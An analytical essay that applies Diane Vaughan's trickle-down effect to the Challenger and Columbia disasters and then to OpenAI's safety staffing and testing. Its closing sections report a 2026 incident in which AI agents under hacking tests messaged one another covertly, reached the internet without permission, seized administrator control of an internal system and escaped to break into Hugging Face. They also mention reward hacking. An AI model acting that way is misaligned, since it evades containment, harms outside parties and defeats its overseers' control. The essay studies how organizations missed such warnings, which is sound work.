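# Diane Vaughan's trickle-down effect and its application to AI developers

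## How NASA's top-level decisions shaped the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "trickle-down effect" for the way decisions at the top of an organization, and in its political surroundings, change how the people doing the hands-on work judge risk. In *The Trickle-Down Effect* (1997, California Management Review 39(2), 80–102), which drew on her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she used the idea to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. In March 1997, she restated the argument in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, an article in the journal Wildfire that included advice for the heads of the US Forest Service.

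Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven astronauts died. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, had built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters. Two rubber-like O-rings sealed each booster joint, the second as a backup to the first. On that cold morning the rings in one joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the booster wall. For years, shuttles had returned from earlier flights with O-ring damage, and each time engineers and managers had cleared the shuttle to fly again.

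People who feared an explosion came to regard that damage as acceptable, and Vaughan traces this change to top-level decisions (her term is "elite decisions"). These are the choices an organization's leaders and funders make about goals, resources, staffing and structure. She argues that they matter most in organizations that do risky work, meaning hands-on technical work in which people must judge dangers that nobody can fully know in advance.

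### The explanation Vaughan rejected

Most people took a simpler account from the press and the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Thiokol's engineers had warned on the eve of the launch against flying in the cold. In this account, managers at Marshall Space Flight Center, NASA's site in Alabama responsible for the boosters, overrode them to keep to the schedule and broke the rules by not telling their superiors about the dispute. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan (1998) places this account under the "amoral calculator" model of misconduct, in which managers weigh the gain from a violation against the likely penalty. Under that model, NASA's managers would have known the danger and sacrificed safety to launch on time.

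Vaughan chose Challenger as a case of organizational misconduct because she believed NASA managers had broken rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes checking the three most controversial supposed violations against NASA's own procedures in the thirteenth month of the project and finding that the managers had followed the rules. She then started over and reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 on. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents in the National Archives and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people in those transcripts had never testified before the Commission.

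One apparent rule violation that Vaughan examined involved a "launch constraint" that NASA put on the boosters after heavy O-ring damage in 1985. The booster project manager waived it before each remaining flight that year, which angered commission members because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". In NASA's procedures, a constraint called for an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had done the review and justified an exception. The rule was a weak safeguard, since a manager could waive the constraint before every flight, but that isn't evidence of deceit.

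The phrase "acceptable risk" was also misunderstood. Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find it on the booster charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan noticed the same phrase on the charts for other shuttle parts. It came from a 1981 NASA document, "The Acceptable Risk Process", which required engineers to decide before each flight whether the risks remaining after all their precautions were tolerable. On the charts, the phrase meant that the engineers had carried out this safety procedure.

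Vaughan's findings also contradict the picture of good engineers and bad managers. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had repeatedly recommended flying with O-ring damage in earlier years. Fifteen working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, but the Commission called as witnesses only the seven who had objected. Vaughan also argues that managers who thought the morning cold was deadly could have waited a few hours, because every launch had a second window in the afternoon, and forecasters expected 40 to 50°F that afternoon. This argument is weaker than the archival evidence, since even 50°F was below the 53°F that the engineers wanted.

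### From the budget to the workplace

Vaughan's causal chain begins with NASA's funding. Congress had funded the Apollo moon program generously, but support for space exploration faded once the program ended. In *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a volume in NASA's own history series, Heppenheimer (1999) gives the White House the central role in what followed. In May 1971, its Office of Management and Budget proposed holding NASA's spending to a peak of $3.2 billion a year for five years, on top of cuts that Heppenheimer traces to 1966. NASA responded with a plan that kept shuttle spending at or below $1 billion a year. Budget officials also pushed for a shuttle that would cost half as much to develop. According to Heppenheimer, when the designers seemed able to deliver one, the officials took this as proof that NASA could cut further.

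President Nixon approved the space shuttle program in January 1972. In its 1972 description, *Space Shuttle*, NASA estimated that development would cost about $5.5 billion over six years and expected the complete vehicle to be operational before 1980, but it first flew in 1981. NASA administrator James Fletcher promised in the agency's announcement that the country would reach space routinely and "at a small fraction of today's cost".

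A promise NASA's leaders made to win over a reluctant Congress is central to Vaughan's argument. They presented the shuttle as a kind of bus that would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites. Income then depended on the number of flights, and further funding depended on meeting the schedule. In July 1982, after the fourth flight, NASA's top officials declared the shuttle "operational" with President Reagan's ceremonial help, meaning that the test period was over and flights would now be routine.

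NASA planned far more shuttle flights than it could carry out. The original plan was for up to 60 launches a year, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. By 1985 NASA had lowered its projection to 24 a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, a number the Commission thought it would probably have missed. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle launch, according to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a review by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The fleet had therefore flown 24 times in almost five years, as many flights as NASA was projecting for a single year.

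The Commission documented the strain on staff and spare parts. Overtime at Kennedy Space Center, the launch site in Florida, reached almost 28 percent in some departments, and many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. In October 1985, managers of the orbiter program asked for $285.3 million for spare parts and logistics but received $83.3 million less, so technicians took parts from one shuttle to fly another. Of about 300 parts Challenger needed before its last flight, 45 came from other shuttles. NASA held the formal readiness review for that flight while the previous mission was still in orbit. Inspectors finished examining that mission's boosters four days after the review and found new O-ring erosion.

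Most of this evidence concerns crews, simulators and spare parts. It shows that the flight rate worsened working conditions across the program, but not whether this changed anyone's view of the O-rings.

Paperwork grew along with the launch schedule. NASA had done most of the Apollo work in house but now relied on contractors, and coordinating them required a large new body of rules. Many NASA engineers now oversaw the contractors' work. The Reagan administration also added reporting requirements for all federal agencies. "We were just getting buried under all this stuff," the manager of the booster project told Vaughan in 1992.

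### Three demands on the engineers

These decisions left engineers with three demands to satisfy at once. The oldest was what Vaughan calls the original technical culture, the Apollo-era insistence on rigorous, quantitative analysis, which allowed hunches in the laboratory but not in a launch decision. The shuttle's funding bargain added political accountability, which in practice meant attention to cost and schedule. The contracts and federal reporting rules strengthened bureaucratic accountability, the duty to follow procedure. Both accountability terms come from Romzek and Dubnick (1987), who had already argued in *Accountability in the Public Sector* that the accident grew partly out of NASA's efforts to manage the many expectations that American politics placed on it. Vaughan calls the combination of all three demands the culture of production, in which people take technical standards,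 rules, and schedule and cost goals for granted together.

Vaughan's best-known idea, the normalization of deviance, describes what happened inside that culture. In this process, an organization gradually comes to officially accept a departure from expected performance as normal because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. Vaughan found the same sequence repeated across launches in the booster records. Engineers found damage, treated it as a sign of increased risk, analyzed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk, and the shuttle flew. The original design allowed for no O-ring damage, so the first acceptance was the decisive step. It set a precedent for every later judgment, and the amount of damage that counted as normal gradually increased.

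Production pressure, meaning pressure to meet schedules, output targets or cost limits, affected the launch mostly by shaping what counted as a reason to stop. The engineers had numbers showing that the joint worked and that the second ring would hold if the first one failed, but they did not know why the joint behaved as it did. Finding out required halting flights for long tests, and an "operational" vehicle was supposed to have finished its testing. As long as the numbers supported flying, an engineer with only a bad feeling had no evidence that the technical culture would accept. The demand for rigor, which had made Apollo safe, now helped keep flights on schedule. People who had followed every procedure also felt that they had done everything they could for safety.

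Cost also influenced which problems got attention. Another booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more of each day on parachutes than on the joints, because if a parachute failed, a reusable booster sank and was expensive to lose. By comparison, he said, "we were just eroding O-rings". Nobody had told him to rank the problems by cost. Of the testimony Vaughan quotes, this comes closest to linking the funding bargain to the O-rings.

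Vaughan argues that the pattern continued despite the mounting damage because the warnings looked different before the accident than after it. She sorts these warnings into three types.

- A mixed signal is a sign of danger followed by signs that all is well. A flight came back with a damaged ring, engineers found a local cause (a piece of lint was enough) and fixed it, and several clean flights followed.
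- A weak signal is hard to interpret, or seems to depend on something unlikely to recur. The launch of January 1985 produced the worst O-ring damage up to that time, after three nights at 19 to 20°F on the pad. Engineers suspected the cold but had no proof, and they did not expect another such run of cold in Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, recalled that there was "no scramble to get temperature data".
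- A routine signal loses its force through repetition. From mid-1985 erosion occurred on every flight. NASA had adopted a procedure that seated the rings more reliably and made erosion more likely, so the engineers read the damage as confirmation that they understood the joint.

Outsiders could have challenged these readings, but they depended on the engineers' own summaries, a problem that Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

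### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The night before the launch, 34 people at the contractor Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and Kennedy in Florida discussed the forecast by telephone. NASA had never made a launch decision by teleconference, and Thiokol's engineers had never recommended against a launch on the eve of it. The temperature at liftoff the next morning was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

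The launch schedule affected how the Thiokol engineers prepared for the meeting. Ground crews would start filling the shuttle's external tank at 12:30 a.m., and canceling after that meant draining it again, which was slow and costly. So the engineers set themselves an 8:15 p.m. Eastern time deadline for starting the discussion. Vaughan stresses that they did this automatically. To meet the deadline, they divided up the charts and faxed each one as they finished it, without reviewing the set together. Some of the people writing the recommendation had not seen the data charts.

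The engineers' argument contradicted itself. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, which had also suffered the worst damage. But their charts included data suggesting that the O-rings would hold at 30°F, and data showing trouble on the warmest launch, at 75°F. Some charts came from earlier presentations, where the same figures had supported flying. The argument was poor by the standards of the original technical culture. Afterward, all but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers.

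Marshall's managers attacked Thiokol's recommendation of a 53°F limit more harshly than usual. They would have to defend any recommendation to superiors who cared about the schedule, and the limit would have applied to every later flight. Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer. A senior Thiokol administrator who knew little about the technology repeated Marshall's objections, the engineers had no new data to offer, and four managers reversed the recommendation. When Thiokol rejoined the call, Marshall asked whether anyone had more to say, and nobody spoke. People at the other two sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The engineers were also unaware that, during the break, the top Marshall decision maker had been listing the people he would need to call to stop the launch.

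Nobody had ordered a launch. The Commission questioned everyone with a key part in the decision under oath and found no outside pressure. It also dismissed the rumor that the White House wanted the crew on the air during the State of the Union address, because NASA schedules no such link in the first 48 hours of a flight. Pressure still influenced the decision through the deadline the engineers chose for themselves and through the managers' knowledge of how a new temperature rule would affect the flight plan. The managers' anger brings Vaughan's account closest to the one she rejects, but the list of phone calls distinguishes the two because it suggests that Marshall expected to accept a recommendation not to launch.

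Vaughan believes a chart of temperature against O-ring damage for all the launches would have met the technical culture's demand for numbers and stopped the launch. Thiokol and NASA had the data but never drew that chart. Two Commission investigators who were not engineers drew it after the accident, and Vaughan reports that the correlation was conclusive. The failure to draw it earlier was partly due to the rush on the evening before the launch, and so to the schedule. It was also partly due to the engineers' belief in 1985 that the cold was a freak event, which a budget cut explains less well.

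### Remedies for leaders

Vaughan writes that after the accident NASA fixed the joint, replaced the responsible individuals and tightened its decision rules, while the people who had made the political bargains mostly avoided scrutiny. This is a little unfair to the Commission, which devoted a chapter to the flight rate and found that NASA had set it without providing the resources to reach it. Unlike Vaughan, however, the Commission did not explain how that mismatch altered the engineers' formal risk assessments.

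Vaughan's main remedy is to match goals to resources. If an agency lacks the people, training or equipment to carry out its policy safely, its leaders should obtain them or drop some activities. NASA's leaders did neither, and promised Congress a fixed number of launches with less money. Although they stressed safety, their other decisions convinced the workforce that the schedule came first.

Vaughan also wants top administrators to commission research on the safety effects of any restructuring before they begin it. She was writing in 1997, when downsizing was fashionable, and she advises them to listen to experienced staff at every level and resist changes that would harm safety, even indirectly. Lower in the organization, she recommends research into why people break or follow rules, and meetings in which junior people feel free to speak. Vaughan proposes that regulators make top administrators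 responsible for matching goals to resources. She notes that a fine can backfire because it adds to the competitive pressure that encouraged the violation.

### The three-link test

Anyone who claims a trickle-down effect should be able to show that a top-level decision changed working conditions and that those new conditions changed a judgment about risk.

The decisions that preceded the Challenger launch are on the public record, and the Commission established the working conditions independently of Vaughan. The evidence that judgments of risk changed rests on her reading of the archive, chiefly of risk assessments from before the accident in which O-ring damage goes from a warning to an acceptable risk. It is harder to establish how much of that change came from the top. Engineers bring some of the habits involved from their training, including trust in numbers and a readiness to settle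 for a design that is good enough. Vaughan writes that such a mistake could happen in an organization working "under optimal conditions". If so, deviance can become normal without any budget cut, and it is more defensible to claim only that NASA's funding bargain took away the time and the tests that might have interrupted the process.

Amoral calculation can involve the same decisions and pressure as a trickle-down effect, but a calculating manager still believes the launch is dangerous and goes ahead anyway. A stiffer penalty might stop the next one. Under a trickle-down effect, people's judgment of the danger has changed, and a threat of punishment does little to people who see nothing wrong in what they are doing. All but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more O-ring damage but no catastrophe. Overtime figures and missed deadlines fit either explanation. To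 tell the two apart, an investigator needs a record, made before the outcome, of how dangerous the people involved thought the work was.

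## The Columbia disaster and the objections to Vaughan's argument

NASA lost a second shuttle on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke up over Texas during re-entry, killing its seven astronauts. Sixteen days earlier, about 82 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Launch cameras filmed the strike. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite pictures of the wing, but managers refused because they considered foam damage something to repair after landing. During re-entry, hot gas entered through the hole the foam had made and melted the wing's aluminum structure.

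After the Challenger disaster, NASA made changes that would have dealt with the cause if it had been bad managers and loose procedures. Vaughan describes them in a later book chapter, *System Effects*. The managers responsible for the flawed decisions moved to other jobs or retired early. NASA built databases to track recurring faults, opened every level of the prelaunch review to engineers, and had astronauts sign the final authorization to launch. It also promised to treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle. But the White House and Congress continued to approve ambitious goals and then limit the money for them. After 87 more flights without a major accident, NASA again lost a crew to a known problem that it had classed as acceptable.

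The Columbia disaster is an imperfect test of outside pressure because NASA never fully carried out one of the main reforms. The Commission that investigated Challenger had asked for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over all of NASA's safety staff. NASA created the office, but each space center kept its own safety organization and funded it from the activities it was supposed to check.

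### From the budget to the foam

The official account of the Columbia disaster is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), and chapter 8 compares it with Challenger. As with Challenger, the chain of causes starts with money. Funding rose after 1986 and then fell again, and a new NASA administrator, Daniel Goldin, introduced the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". NASA handed more work to contractors and cut its own safety staff, assuming the contractors would take over responsibility for safety. The board found employees who held more than one safety post, including one who held at least three.

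The cuts also left NASA less able to check its contractors' work. During Columbia's flight, Boeing analysts estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the impact was 400 times outside the model's validated limits. NASA's engineers and managers accepted the result without knowing the model well enough to judge it. Vaughan adds that NASA had failed to monitor staff losses during a Boeing relocation, which weakened the analysis.

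The deadline was February 2004, the date NASA's managers had set for launching Node 2, a module of the International Space Station. Delays over other faults had used up all the slack in the schedule, and employees worked evenings and weekends to meet the date. The board thought employees learned from this that the schedule mattered, whatever their leaders said about safety.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank and damaged a ring on one of the boosters. NASA knew of no foam loss from that spot in the previous ten years. Managers had classed each earlier case as an "in-flight anomaly", but this time they chose the lower status of "action". They first set a deadline for the fix that fell after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. Nobody tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of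 a wing.

After the foam strike on Columbia, managers asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for satellite pictures but did not tell them how. NASA engineers normally had to prove that it was safe to fly, but now they had to prove that it was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had on the eve of the Challenger launch. They needed the pictures as evidence but could not get them. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, repeatedly described foam as a maintenance problem. She also wanted to avoid delaying the next mission, for which she was due to manage launch integration.

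Ham made these remarks in meetings before anyone knew what would happen, so they can help distinguish a changed judgment of risk from amoral calculation. They suggest that she believed the crew was safe, but they don't prove it, since a manager with a schedule to protect also had a reason to say the crew was safe even if she doubted it.

The budget cuts, the deadline, and their effects on staffing and time are well documented, but their effect on how NASA judged risk is harder to establish. From the design stage, NASA expected damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for replacing them, so when foam damaged tiles on the first flight in 1981, engineers treated it as a maintenance issue. They didn't write a series of worried memos about the foam, as engineers had about the O-rings. The cuts of the 1990s can't have created this view of foam damage, which was already established,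 but they could have removed the people and time needed to question it. The decisions of October 2002 are the best evidence that they did.

### Structural secrecy in the Flight Readiness Review

Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy explains why senior officials did not step in. Division of labor and hierarchy can hide the seriousness of a problem from the people who could intervene, even when nobody conceals anything. Everyone at NASA knew about the foam, but senior officials had no independent way to judge how dangerous it was.

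The Flight Readiness Review was supposed to provide that judgment. It had four levels, and Vaughan describes it as formal, adversarial and open to all. The engineers and managers responsible for a component assessed its faults first, and reviewers at each higher level relied on their evidence and conclusions. Presentations became shorter as the parts of the shuttle came together, and each level had to reach a consensus, so doubts tended to disappear on the way up. Top administrators ended up with signatures confirming that the risk was acceptable, all based on the original assessment. A House committee had pointed out after Challenger that such a review could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that project managers had already accepted.

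Something similar happened within days while Columbia was in orbit. The engineers assessing the strike presented the Crater analysis as incomplete and uncertain. A manager then gave Ham's team a short spoken summary of their presentation that omitted the uncertainty. Safety representatives attended the meetings but only listened and agreed.

Any large organization has to summarize, so some structural secrecy would exist even with a generous budget. Funding matters more for remedying it. A safety office with its own money and staff could have run tests and challenged the engineers' assessment, but NASA's safety staff depended on the program they were checking.

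### What the board asked for and what NASA did

The board addressed its demands to people well above the engineers. It asked the White House and Congress to accept that their decisions had contributed to the accident, and to match NASA's goals to its resources. Within NASA, it called for a technical authority funded by headquarters with no responsibility for schedule or cost, and for a headquarters safety office with real power over the centers. It also wanted mission managers to learn to seek dissent, and leaders to study the side effects of a reorganization before starting one.

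The reaction in Washington was mixed. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) describes a teleconference with the House committee that oversees NASA. One person asked whether criminal charges were appropriate. Another became angry when Vaughan explained that production pressure would continue unless Congress gave NASA enough money for its new goals. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, publicly promised to "fully comply" with the board. At a retreat for NASA's leaders that October, a senior official said headquarters was looking into what it would mean to "legally comply" instead.

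NASA did try to reduce its commitments by planning to phase out the Hubble telescope program and eventually the shuttle. But the Bush administration had added Mars exploration to the agency's goals, and the initial funds did not cover both that work and the repairs to the shuttle program. NASA also designed a new engineering and safety center before the board published its report, then discovered that the center was not the independent authority the board wanted.

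The board had been vague about how to change NASA's culture, and NASA's response was narrowest on this point. On 16 December 2003 NASA invited bids for a three-year program of cultural change, with proposals due on 6 January, a deadline it later extended by ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months. The winning company, Behavioral Science Technology, surveyed the workforce, with a 40 percent response rate. Vaughan doubts that such a survey could capture patterns across the agency, or that insiders can see their own culture clearly. The company's summary of the board's findings included poor communication, overconfidence from past success and decisions made outside the rules, but left out the budgets and schedules behind them. Its remedy was to train managers to listen and to encourage engineers to speak up. Vaughan wrote while this work was still going on, so she was judging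 only NASA's early response.

### How independent was the board?

Vaughan wrote chapter 8 of the report, so the board's agreement with her does not independently confirm her argument. The chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, read her book two weeks after the accident, and her 1997 article on the trickle-down effect circulated among the board and its staff. She testified in April 2003 and later joined the paid staff. Vaughan openly acknowledges all this and writes that she lost the ability to criticize the board.

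The board's evidence deserves more weight than its endorsement. Its members did extensive fieldwork of their own and went through Vaughan's chapter line by line. Gehman at first objected that history was "a scene setter, not a cause". When Vaughan testified, she had seen no evidence that production pressure had directly affected the decisions about Columbia, and she told the board about the limits of her data. A field investigator reported such evidence later, close to the deadline. So Vaughan did not simply assume from the start that the pressure had affected those decisions, although the board was already using her concepts to organize its findings when the investigator's report arrived.

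Vaughan had also predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her 1996 book, but the prediction is less impressive because the estimated risk per flight alone made one likely. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Challenger commission, had put the odds of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the 88 flights after Challenger, up to and including Columbia's last, was nearly 60 percent.

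### Two cases that ended in disaster

Both of Vaughan's main cases came to her attention because people died. If thousands of organizations cut budgets, rush to meet deadlines and accept small faults without harm, studying two that failed will exaggerate the danger. Vaughan partly concedes this, warning that hindsight draws attention to everything negative before an accident and hides the mistakes that NASA's reforms prevented. She also notes that researchers know little about organizations that reversed such a decline.

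The board did have a comparison within NASA. In the same years and under the same budgets, NASA halted launches, sometimes for months, to repair faulty wiring and cracked metal balls in the fuel system. Engineers could see how those faults might destroy a shuttle. This supports Vaughan's case against the theory of amoral calculation, because managers willing to trade lives for the schedule would have kept flying. But it also limits her claim. The same top-level decisions lay behind both the faults NASA fixed and the ones it tolerated, so the budget alone can't explain the difference. Pressure seems to have caused harm where the danger was ambiguous and finding out more would have taken time.

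### Culture and power

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), objected in the book's 1999 edition that Vaughan had attributed to culture what she should have attributed to power. He argued that managers at NASA and Thiokol used their authority to override engineers, and that no theory of shared beliefs was needed to explain it. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) argues more broadly that talk of "safety culture" hides conflicts of interest inside organizations and often places responsibility on the workers who have the least authority.

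Vaughan's theory is less open to this charge than the word "culture" suggests, since it starts with the people who control the money. *There is safety in power, or power in safety* (Dekker and Nyce, 2013) quotes Perrow's own 1984 observation that accident inquiries tend to stop once they can blame the operator, because blaming the design or the management would cost more. Vaughan looks beyond the operator. Chapter 8 also deals with rank. Engineers kept quiet in front of Ham partly because of her position, and a tile expert with an office in the prestigious shuttle program persuaded managers about a wing material outside his expertise.

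The objection has more force for the Challenger teleconference. Meiksins (1997), in the otherwise favorable *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, suggests that the hierarchy between NASA and its contractor may have shaped the decision, since Thiokol apparently raised its concerns only after NASA asked, and NASA reacted aggressively. He also notes that Vaughan had limited access to events inside Thiokol, so its engineers may have been more worried in earlier years than her records show. If they were, part of what she interprets as a change in their judgment of risk was silence toward a powerful client. Silbey's complaint fits NASA's response to Columbia even better, because a program of surveys and listening skills did not change the distribution of power.

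### Individual responsibility

The angriest criticism came from the philosopher Robert Allinson. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (1998), he accuses Vaughan of treating managers as machine parts that could not have acted otherwise. He quotes her statement that top NASA officials "purposefully weakened" the internal safety system, and asks how she can then call the disaster a mistake. He also argues that the burden of proof always lay with those who wanted to launch, since nobody can prove that a flight will fail. He adds that the astronauts had a right to know about the O-rings.

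Some of these objections confuse explaining a decision with excusing it. But Vaughan did write that the group was unlikely to have decided otherwise, and two Thiokol employees showed that people in the same culture could resist. Roger Boisjoly argued against the launch although he said he had "no data to quantify it". Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center, refused to sign the launch recommendation, and a superior in Utah signed it instead. The shuttle flew anyway, which shows the limits of relying on individual courage. Dekker and Nyce criticize another scholar, Feldman, who wanted engineers to lose their licenses if they failed to prevent harm. That threat would have led Boisjoly and McDonald to do little more than they already had.

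The board took a position between Allinson and the view he attributes to Vaughan. It wrote that individuals "always must assume responsibility for their actions", but that NASA could not solve its problems through resignations and transfers. NASA's history after Challenger supports the second point. Allinson's question about the top officials is harder to answer. He shows from Vaughan's own evidence that these officials cut safety staff and testing and ignored outside warnings that the shuttle was not ready for routine flights. Her archive of engineering decisions can show that the engineers came to believe the O-rings were safe. It is much weaker evidence of what the people who set the budgets believed, and some of them may have made the same calculation that she rules out for people lower in the organization.

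## Staff, computing power and testing time at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a frontier AI developer, meaning that it builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like NASA's leaders, its executives decide what resources and how much time safety staff get. Resignations, leaks and company statements have made many of these decisions public. Their effect on staff members' judgments of risk is much harder to trace than it was at NASA, where Vaughan could follow such judgments from flight to flight in the agency's files.

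### Computing power for the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI pledged to give it, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. Some later accounts, including a guide by inkeybit, describe this as 20 percent of OpenAI's total computing power, which would have been a larger promise because the company kept acquiring more. Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and the same chips can train or run a product.

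Ten months later both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. On 17 May 2024 Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to the promised 20 percent and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The pledge covered four years, so OpenAI could in theory have caught up later if it had kept the team.

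Leike ran the team and put his name to his account, so it is good evidence of a shortage, although he was also in dispute with the people he blamed. But he stayed worried and left, so the shortage had not persuaded him that the danger was acceptable. A commentary in Lawfare finds it implausible that OpenAI had simply closed a division it no longer needed. Sutskever and Leike had skills that went well beyond safety work, so they had little reason to exaggerate a danger to keep their jobs.

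Departures can still change how an organization judges risk. In Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to 16. If the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will on average be less worried, even though nobody has changed their mind. Vaughan found a different process at Thiokol, where the same engineers changed their minds. AI researchers can also leave more easily than booster engineers could, and Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor.

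### Testing before release

The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a clearer case of schedule pressure. According to a Washington Post story in the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol for catastrophic dangers. The company had invited employees to a party for the product before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source told the Post.

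OpenAI gave the Post two different answers, which techyes reproduces. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety. An unnamed representative acknowledged that OpenAI had compressed the review into one week, and called this "just not the best way to do it". This admission confirms that the testers worked on a compressed schedule, but it does not establish that they thought the model safer than their evidence allowed.

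In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a similar squeeze on testing time before the release of o3, a model designed to reason through problems step by step. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier. In Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, a person familiar with the testing says it was more thorough "when [the technology] was less important" and attributes the rush to demand. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. This is partly a fair answer, since a short test can be as good as a long one if software does the same work. To judge that answer, an outsider would need to know which checks OpenAI dropped and which it automated.

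The most serious report so far is a September 2026 New York Times story, which The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees had emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), an account of the story by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that, according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions.

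The Times reporters saw the employees' messages, which were written before the incident and are therefore better evidence than recollections. The messages show that two people thought the testing was unsafe, but not what the executives thought. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, takes the exchange as proof of greed, which is the simplest form of the theory of amoral calculation. But the executives may have thought the warning was exaggerated, in which case their judgment of the risk is what needs explaining.

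In all these reports, executives openly put speed first, and staff noticed and objected. Vaughan's effect is harder to see. Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline before the Challenger launch. The equivalent at OpenAI would be a tester who takes the launch date for granted, runs whatever checks fit in the time available, and sincerely approves the thinner results as good enough. None of these reports describes such a tester, but that is weak evidence that they are rare, because reporters depend on people who resent the pressure, and someone who takes the deadline for granted has no complaint to bring them.

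David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, gives the closest description of such a process. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI works by "trial and error", finding problems and then improving its guardrails, and that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The process Robinson describes resembles the history of the shuttle's boosters, but OpenAI pursues its approach openly and calls it "iterative deployment", whereas NASA never announced a policy of flying with eroded O-rings.

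### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident led to the nearest thing OpenAI has had to an accident inquiry, a technical report published on 26 August. In it, OpenAI describes several points at which staff saw that something was wrong, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

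- In late May an internal team observed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. Le Fil IA's *Le piratage de Hugging Face pourrait révéler des problèmes culturels chez OpenAI* (2026) describes the work under way as training, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, calls it an evaluation. Both report that OpenAI let it continue.
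- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that agents were using an internal system to communicate. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the same system had failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut the system down, made repairs and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

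The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after another internal alert.

OpenAI writes that in early July the importance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". If so, this is structural secrecy of the kind Vaughan described. A team had seen the messages in May and responders had seen them in June, but the people with the authority to act did not understand what the messages meant. This doesn't contradict the Times story that top executives received a warning, because the two employees had written months earlier about poor monitoring in general, not about these messages.

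The advice of 27 June matters most for the three-link test because it is a judgment of risk that staff made before the outcome. OpenAI does not explain why they gave it. The people on call may have been reluctant to hold up an evaluation that others were waiting for. But the evaluation was meant to measure how well the models could hack, so signs of hacking may have looked like evidence that it was working. Staff could have read the signs that way without a deadline, just as NASA's engineers could see foam damage as routine without a budget cut.

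Familiarity may have had a similar effect. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a method its trainers never intended, as "a common problem". The company also says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Staff who had dealt with many such cases might well have taken the messages for another one. This is a guess, and nobody has published the records that could confirm it.

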